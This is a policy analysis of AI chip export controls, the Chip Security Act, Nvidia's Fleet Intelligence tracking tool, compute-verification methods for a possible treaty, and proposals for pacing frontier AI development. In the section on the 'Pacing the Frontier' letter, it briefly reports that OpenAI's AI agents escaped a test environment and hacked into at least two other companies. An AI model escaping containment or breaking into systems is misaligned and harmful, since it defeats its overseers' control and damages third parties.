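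CSET wants BIS to let companies try different methods before it chooses one, and to make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip has changed owners several times. That body would in effect keep a registry of exported chips, which most treaty proposals also need. Two years earlier, IAPS had suggested combining a registry with the pings.

### The Chip Security Act

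Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, the same month BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. That rule had invited foreign operators to use ping times to prove that their chips had not left the country. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* praised this approach because companies would pay for security tools if the tools earned them better access to foreign markets. Once the rule was gone, BIS could no longer offer that reward. Cotton's bill would have made the checks compulsory instead.

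The bill covered the two export categories for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, these products would have needed "chip security mechanisms" before export, which might include export certificates, regular check-ins with a server, or software that authenticates the chip. Exporters would have had to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

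In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the Chip Security Act. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, disclaims legal expertise but quotes the text at length and compares its deadlines with the original's.

| Provision | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism on exported chips | within 180 days | within one year |
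| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | within 180 days | within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | within one year | within two years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms judged appropriate | mandatory | optional |

If the president signed the March text at the end of December 2026, the basic requirement could take effect as late as the end of 2027. The assessment could take until the end of 2028, and the Commerce Department would then have up to two more years to require anything stronger. Rehman wants the department to move much faster, and assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, lengthened the deadlines.

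The definition of a security mechanism matters more than the dates. A mechanism can be software, firmware (the permanent software that controls a chip), hardware or something physical, and the listed examples include "periodic on-site audits". The Commerce Department would need to choose only one method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists a company's own attestation as an option alongside inspections and pings. If the department didn't want to burden exporters, it could therefore accept signed statements, much as the Diffusion Rule did for small orders. It would have a legal justification, because the bill requires reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable".

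The March text would rightly require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. They would have to report a chip that stopped responding even without evidence of a crime.

The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it would miss chips already in foreign data centres until they were next transferred. A registry that starts with new chips would have the same gap.

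In mid-November 2026 the Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill, according to Newsroom America. Congressional leaders had not released the final text by 4 December, so negotiators could still drop the Act or change its deadlines again.

### Whether it would work

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The objection had some basis because nobody had run a compulsory system across many countries and thousands of owners. The narrower claim that the technique can't work on existing chips was already weak. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites demonstrations on Nvidia's H100. James Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think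 adding the function would be much work for Nvidia, because the communication hardware is already there.

Nvidia belongs to the association and seems to have agreed with Petrie in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said in November 2026 that the company's representatives had told him in technical talks, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not answer a request for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill, so his account alone would be weak evidence. But Nvidia had already publicly acknowledged that it could develop a way for chips to transmit limited location data, and at the end of November it announced a requirement of its own.

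Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that the bill doesn't fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. A chip may pass from Nvidia to a server maker, then a distributor, then a cloud company that later resells it, and the original exporter can't vouch for all of them. This is a good argument against making each exporter responsible, and CSET's proposal for one central body addresses it directly.

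Rehman, who wants a stronger bill, objects to "periodic" inspections because operators who know when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand, and points out that nuclear inspectors rely on short notice for this reason. The March text allows surprise visits but doesn't require them. The Commerce Department could require them in its regulations. Combining visits with pings would also help, because a smuggler can borrow chips for the day of an audit but would find it much harder to make missing chips respond to pings from the right place every night.

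Nvidia's main public objection has been about security. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes the company's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware," and replies that the Act forbids such things. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as a kill switch. A manufacturer could still add one, and a later Congress could still ask for one. Foster has said he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which owners would need a licence to operate an advanced chip and the chip could not connect until someone had verified it. A person who fears that location checks will lead to remote control could reasonably cite that plan.

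### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, seven months after Cotton introduced the bill, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an opt-in tool that let customers see all their chips in one place, spot machines in poor health and check cryptographically that nobody had altered them. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

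The software became less optional after the Megaspeed scandal. By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to a report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It would also keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the products were still there (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

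Fleet Intelligence estimates location from data that servers report about themselves and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It also uses attestation, in which the chip signs a report on its own condition. Voltgrid News adds that only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support attestation, so the H100 and H200 do not.

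Nvidia said the tool was monitoring more than 100,000 chips. If all of them were Blackwells, they would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, or little more than 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. The new requirement should raise that share, but Nvidia has not said when it will start, which chips it covers or what will happen to companies that refuse.

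Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to prove location and identity when BIS audits them, and has not said whether BIS will get the data at other times. A seller that monitors its own customers also has a reason not to check them closely. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and reporting servers, to avoid that conflict of interest.

Customers may find the tool worth accepting if it speeds up licences. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a base in Malaysia, worried that the new American rules might end up "vilifying an entire region". But he told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. The Diffusion Rule offered approved operators the same bargain, but now Nvidia supplies the tool.

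Nvidia would probably have developed software of this kind anyway, because people who run data centres want to know which machines are failing. Its decision to make the software compulsory is harder to explain without government pressure. The decision came two weeks after the remote access rule and three days before Jensen Huang, its chief executive, testified to senators. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government. The stopgap campaign therefore left behind working software that a later rule could require, although Nvidia owns it and can change the terms.

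### Beijing's response

The best evidence that tracking has reduced trust in the United States is China's summons of Nvidia at the end of July 2025, when the Chinese internet regulator raised both the alleged back doors in the H20 chip and the American tracking proposals. Within days, a senior American official confirmed that Washington was exploring better ways to track chips and had discussed possible software or physical changes to them (Bloomberg Government, *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says*, 2025).

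Nvidia answered that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It argued that hackers would find any such feature and that no secret back door could be good. The statement had to reassure Chinese customers and discourage American politicians from asking for the feature, but it seems to have persuaded few people in either group.

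Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* reports, citing two people with direct knowledge, that American authorities secretly put location devices in some shipments of advanced chips. The authorities used this cruder form of tracking only on shipments under investigation, to build cases against smugglers, and the trackers were not part of the chips. But Chinese officials who suspected that American hardware might contain something undeclared could now cite a published example.

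H20 sales in China collapsed after the summons, and purchases of the H200 later stalled too. *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (Lohn, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate China had bought none of the newly permitted chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that some researchers had estimated the new policy would allow Chinese buyers just under a million H200s.

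The timing suggests that the tracking proposals did some damage, but doesn't show how much. Beijing was already pushing its companies towards Chinese chips, which Lohn thinks it prefers, and a security scare is a convenient reason to make them switch. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Beijing can approve imports selectively or require buyers to buy Chinese chips too. A government convinced that the H200 contained a spying device would be unlikely to do either. Chinese companies also kept renting and smuggling American chips, which suggests that they were less worried than the regulator.

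Beijing's objection to the tracking proposals was probably sincere, but it also served China's industrial policy, and Beijing might well have restricted chip purchases without them. From May 2025, Chinese officials could cite a bill instead of only speculating about what Washington might do with the chips.

### A tool that both sides could accept

The Chip Security Act would apply to chips sent to any foreign country, so it would presumably cover those that China buys under licence. Chinese data centres would have to submit to an American check, with no similar check on American data centres. In return they would get only the chips, which Beijing has not been eager to buy.

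The measurement is neutral, in that a landmark run by Chinese officials in Singapore could time a reply as accurately as an American one, because both rely on the speed of light. Transformer points out that the method needn't expose the data a chip is processing or its exact position. It is one of the least intrusive ways to check on a chip from a distance.

The check depends on trusting the chip's key and firmware, and Nvidia controls both. To add the ping function, Nvidia would have to send out new firmware, and a Chinese engineer might ask what else a later update could add. If China wanted to confirm that American chips were staying in declared data centres, it would have to worry that Nvidia could give Washington copies of the keys, allowing a decoy to answer for a chip that had moved. No promise from Nvidia would settle either concern. Both sides would need to inspect the firmware and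 have some control over the keys.

As Aarne and Petrie observed, a government can enforce its own export controls without solving these problems. CSET's suggestion of a third party certified by BIS would deal with Nvidia's conflict of interest but leave an American agency in charge. The measuring technique, the experience of running it, and evidence of its error rate are most likely to carry over to a treaty. The servers and contracts that support it would mostly need replacing.

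The records might be more useful than the software. Rehman points to a section of the March text that lets the Commerce Department record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, and argues that such records could later help verify a treaty. Inspectors could start from this list, and China could check the entries against what it found in a building without having to trust American firmware. The bill lets the department decide whether to keep the records.

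## What verification designs could reuse from today's rules

A list of chips and their owners would give treaty inspectors a place to start. The inspectors would also have to find out what the chips had computed, without learning the secrets of the companies and armed forces that use them. Researchers published several designs for this in 2025 and 2026, and most combine methods because every method has gaps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance this way, but only after significant research progress.

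### Checking a computation without seeing the data

Harack and colleagues designed their verification scheme for the hardest case, in which AI improves quickly and a treaty covers even military and intelligence uses. The scheme relies on *cryptographic commitments*, which are short strings computed from files. A commitment doesn't reveal the file, but anyone who later receives the file can confirm that the commitment came from it.

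A data centre would send commitments to the verifier as it worked. To check a job, the verifier would ask the operator to bring the underlying data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and were monitoring. Software that both sides had approved would examine the data there and release only the result, for example that a training run had stayed under the limit.

The operator of a training run would need a full record of the data, algorithm, settings and copies of the model saved along the way. The verifier could repeat parts of the run to see whether each saved copy led to the next. Harack and colleagues call such evidence a *proof of training*. An agreement could also require the chips to stay locked until the neutral data centre had approved the training plan.

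No such neutral data centre exists, and Harack and colleagues concede that it isn't yet clear whether anyone can build one. They estimate that a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that covering more of the world's computing power would take one to three years of intense effort.

### Hardware inside the chip

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and usefulness in different settings, and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. The most direct way to enforce a compute threshold would be *metering*, in which a chip counts its own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, and owners can access them through the chip's firmware.

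One proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with an allowance of computation that a regulator would have to renew. Together the blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100's transistors. Another proposal would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the chip, where it could monitor everything that entered and left. Nobody has built a working prototype of either.

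Proof of training is also at the research stage, because nobody has shown that the existing protocols are secure. *Confidential computing*, which lets an outsider confirm what software a chip ran without seeing the data, is already on sale. But Ansari reports that Nvidia's version on the H100 did not cover jobs spread over several chips, as all large training runs are.

Ansari thinks it is enough for tampering with the hardware to leave traces that inspectors could find later, a standard taken from nuclear inspections. The hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. A government with specialised laboratories could open and alter a few chips, but it would struggle to alter thousands.

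### Devices outside the chip

Devices that sit outside the chip don't require Nvidia or Huawei to redesign anything. The two sides could make them together in older factories, which would make the devices easier for each side to trust. Harack and colleagues think it might be possible to design and install them within several months with a focused effort.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a device for every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute a fingerprint, which is a type of commitment, of all the traffic. The verifier would receive only the fingerprints and would later choose some at random. The operator would then have to produce the matching data so that a trusted facility could repeat the work. If an operator misreported a fraction p of its records, k random checks would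 catch at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With 3,200 checks, a verifier would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreported one record in a thousand, however much traffic the site handled.

The operator could also watch the verifier's line through a passive optical splitter, to confirm that only fingerprints were leaving. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. The device would not stop an undeclared job from running, but it would make the results hard to get out. Somebody would still have to make sure that the building had no other connections.

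Repeating a job exactly is hard because chips round numbers as they add them, so adding in a different order changes the last digits of the result. If a verifier has to tolerate small differences, someone could hide something in them. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that Nvidia chips running common software gave identical results whenever the chip model, software versions and a few other settings matched. The exceptions came from software for certain compressed models.

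Only one of those settings, the number of requests the chip handles at once, changes from moment to moment, so an operator would have to log one extra whole number per step. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also wrote a program for ordinary processors that exactly reproduced the results of four Nvidia chips, so a verifier might not need the operator's hardware, and a check could end in a pass or fail. The experiments ran finished models and did not test training.

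*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a method that needs no access to data. The researchers recorded 23.4 hours of a chip's electric current while it was idle, running finished models or training. They fitted a detector using only the permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training the researchers tried to disguise in five ways.

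The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. A single alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate, a site with a sensor on each of its 10,000 chips would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The method also needs initial recordings that contain only permitted work. If the operator trains a model while making them, the detector can miss later training without any sign of a fault.

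These outside devices best suit an agreement that lets companies run existing models for customers (*inference*) but not train new ones. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so a verifier can obstruct training by limiting communication. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates which measures a government could introduce securely with a year's notice. It finds that removing the fastest cables between racks and capping data rates are feasible, and that repeating a sample of outputs probably is, but that wiping the chips' memory every few minutes may be impractical.

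Looser versions of these measures would let developers adapt their training methods. To be confident of a substantial slowdown, the author wanted at least one strict version, such as proof that declared work accounted for more than 95% of a site's computation. Nobody had demonstrated such a proof when the analysis first appeared, but the author later added that prototypes would probably follow within months.

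### What current rules would contribute

| What a verifier must establish | Main method | Readiness | What rules and company practice supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds each chip | tracking from the factory, a registry | near-term | export licence files, delivery reports for five countries |
| Where each chip is | signal delays, visits | near-term | Nvidia's monitoring tool, some site checks |
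| Whether hidden sites exist | satellites, power data, informants | mostly reliable above about 10,000 H100s | smuggling investigations |
| What an operator claims to have computed | logs and declarations | available now | reports on models, few on data centres |
| Whether the claim is true | network devices, repeated jobs | demonstrations in months, wide use in years | nothing |
| How much a chip has computed | metering on the chip | no working prototype | rules for counting operations |
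| How a developer trained a model | proof of training | research stage | nothing |

Verification designs could reuse the records that export licensing creates more easily than the licences themselves. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six track chip production and only three include export controls on AI chips. Good records of new chips would also reduce the hardest job, which is finding hidden chips. If every new chip entered a monitored site, inspectors would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

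Reporting duties matter because repeating a job or matching a fingerprint tests a claim someone has already made. Five of the eight proposals require operators to report how they use computing power. The quarterly reports BIS proposed in 2024 came closest to this, while the documents state laws require would give a verifier little to test.

Cloud companies already hold much of the data verification would need, because they record chip-hours, power and network use for billing. Ansari reports that software trained on such data identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody had systematically tested it against customers trying to avoid detection. BIS's unfinished rule for cloud companies would have turned some of that data into government records.

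The rules for counting operations could carry over almost unchanged, but the thresholds might not. Four of the eight proposals limit training, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty, would monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s. BIS's remote access rule starts at the equivalent of 758 H100s, and Biden's order covered clusters of about 50,500.

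The current rules train few people to check computations. Commerce Department agents look for diverted chips, and auditors under the Illinois law will review safety procedures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has employee-level access at Anthropic. That access is closer to what a treaty inspector would need, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily.

No American compute rule in force requires metering or proof of training, or funds research on either. The Chip Security Act would order a study of stronger mechanisms for exported chips, but the bill is about where chips go. No stopgap has moved the United States and China towards a neutral data centre that both would trust.

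### How quickly unequipped chips accumulate

Hardware that engineers have to build into a chip can't be added to chips already sold, so the date when a rule starts matters a great deal. Suppose that the world's installed computing power doubles every nine months, that no chips retire, and that every chip sold after the start date carries the new hardware. Then the share of computing power without it, T months later, is

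2^(−T/9).

This gives about 40% after 12 months, 16% after 24 and 6% after 36.

The nine-month figure comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. After a few years of steady growth in sales, the total stock grows at almost the same pace. Growth has already slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and could slow further. If the stock doubled only every 18 months, the share without the hardware after two years would be 40% instead of 16%. Retiring old chips would reduce that share.

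At this pace, cumulative sales would grow from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 50 million at the end of 2026. A rule that started then would leave those 50 million without the hardware, even as their share of the total fell. They would be enough for about a thousand clusters of the size in Biden's order. Delaying the rule by nine more months would double the number to 100 million.

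*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains why even a small share of unmonitored chips matters. Checks on how chips are used work only on the chips a verifier monitors, and a developer can do some of the important research with relatively few. A verifier could therefore have high confidence in compliance only if it monitored virtually all the relevant clusters.

Repeal has the same effect as delay. Eighteen months passed between BIS's decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule and the rule that replaced it. On these assumptions, the world's stock of computing power quadrupled in that time, so three quarters of what existed in November 2026 entered the market during the gap.

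The loss is smaller for records than for built-in hardware, because sellers keep files. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the first 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Nvidia can also add location software to some chips after sale, and a network device works with chips of any age. The formula therefore applies most strictly to metering, which no current rule advances.

It also suggests that metering could spread faster than Ansari expects once the first equipped chips go on sale. Ansari cites an estimate of four years, but under the formula 84% of computing power would be metered after two. The remaining 16% would still be very large. If development took 18 months from the end of 2026, about 200 million H100-equivalents without meters would already exist when the first metered chip shipped. All of this assumes that every chipmaker complies, including those in China.

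### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a slowdown at that time.

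A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The dilemma is that each company may want everyone to slow down but loses ground if it does so alone.

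The signatories came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. They included senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A little under half of the signatures came from Anthropic, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

Dean Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI, also signed. He had argued against compute thresholds and for delaying regulation until the dangers were clearer. He said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. On this view, someone can support building verification tools without supporting restrictions on anyone, so people who disagree about stopgap rules can still agree on the tools.

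### A sequence planned in advance

The following week, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, proposed measures for American companies in *How to pace the US frontier*. It presented them as tentative because it had spent less than a week on them.

The first measure is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The AI Futures Project calls this a stopgap and thinks the government could impose it with almost no preparation. If dangerous abilities still seemed far away, skipping the pause might be better.

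Next, the government would choose one of two ways to let development resume slowly. It could set minimum shares for how companies use their computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving models. Companies would have to publish the safety research and nearly all its code. A regulator would find it hard to tell safety research from other research, but a company that had to publish its results would gain little by using the safety share to get ahead of its rivals.

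At those levels, a company with a million H100s would keep 50,000 for its own development. Running at top speed, those chips could still perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The floors would slow companies down considerably, but they would not keep every training run below the American threshold.

The alternative would limit which models companies can use for AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would have the most effect if AI systems were speeding up research rapidly, and little if they weren't, so the AI Futures Project hopes sceptics might accept it.

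The last measure would replace these limits with a cap on risk. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, which would have to stay below a maximum of perhaps 1% a month. The AI Futures Project calls that figure enormously high in one sense, since American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. It prefers this approach in principle because a risk cap would reward companies for safer methods rather than merely for slowness.

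But it warns that "a poor implementation could crowd out other harder-to-game approaches". Companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and nobody could easily prove that a judgement was biased, whereas an auditor can settle whether a company spent 70% of its computing power on customers. A hostile government could also use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a floor that applies to everyone.

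Under this plan, a later rule could crowd out a stronger earlier one if the government replaced a crude limit that worked with a subtle one that companies could manipulate. Keeping the floors in force until the assessors had a track record would reduce that risk, though companies would lose some of the flexibility that makes the last step attractive.

Some of each step would carry over to the next, because auditors with access inside the companies would enforce them all. Not everything would, since checking how a company divides its chips is very different from judging whether a model might escape control. The AI Futures Project therefore wants trials of every measure now, starting with a minimum of 5% to 20% for safety research. It also wants companies and auditors to agree in advance on what access the auditors would get.

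The plan has no fixed dates. It expresses confidence that strong limits should begin once AI can fully automate software engineering, and gives median estimates for that milestone ranging from 2027 to 2030. It acknowledges that by the time everyone agreed the milestone had passed, more dangerous ones might have passed too. The EU's trial carbon market avoided this problem because the start date for its second phase was set before the first phase began.

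Ansari proposes a different order, based on which mechanisms are ready. Governments would begin with national rules that use cloud companies' records and customer checks, then add bilateral agreements that use export controls and chip tracking. A treaty with metering and proof of training would come last, after six to eight years or more. Ansari's later layers would be harder to cheat, while the last step in the AI Futures plan would depend more on judgement. Ansari also cautions against laws that require mechanisms nobody has built, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility.

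Some preparations make sense whether governments start with stopgap rules or with verification. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments track chips and chipmaking equipment now, even if they keep the information to themselves. They also advise against putting AI data centres next to weapons sites, because a government would be reluctant to admit inspectors there later.

### Going straight to a treaty, or waiting

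Some critics think careful sequencing understates the danger. Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter a good step, but thought it should have asked for the option to "stop" before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with that wording, but thought many signatories would not have signed a letter that included it.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how governments could act before metering exists. If a verifier can't be sure what some chips are doing, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they are off. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat complete shutdown as a reliable last resort. With this approach, governments could still have a treaty without the missing technology, but it would be more expensive.

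This weakens the claim that the world needs years of stopgaps before it can verify anything. Earlier rules would still be useful, because inspectors can confirm that a chip is off only if they know where it is. A good registry would therefore help a hastily signed treaty more than a prototype meter would. The main obstacle would be political, since governments would have to idle equipment that companies had spent enormous sums on.

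The United States and China might each have to shut down the large majority of their AI chips for a time if they have to act without preparation, according to the AI Futures Project. If verification devices were ready to install, companies could keep serving customers while a ban on training took effect.

In Mowshowitz's summary, Tim Fist points out that the letter does not specify the interventions or give legislators conclusive evidence of the danger. Fist suggests starting with more expertise inside government, more transparency from companies and better enforcement of chip export controls. Mowshowitz supports all of this but warns against doing only this, because diplomacy takes time.

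One argument against slowing down too soon is that it might use up part of the American lead over China and leave less room to slow down later. The AI Futures Project thinks this is less clear than it seems, because China could steal very capable models from American companies that raced ahead with poor security. Its members still disagree about how worthwhile strong limits would be now, partly because they expect AI to automate software engineering at different times. They estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely.

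Delaying restrictions on companies is easier to defend than delaying work on verification devices. Harack and colleagues' crash programme would also take about a year and would cover only a few data centres. If the United States paused first and only then started on the devices, the first ones might be ready just as its lead ran out.
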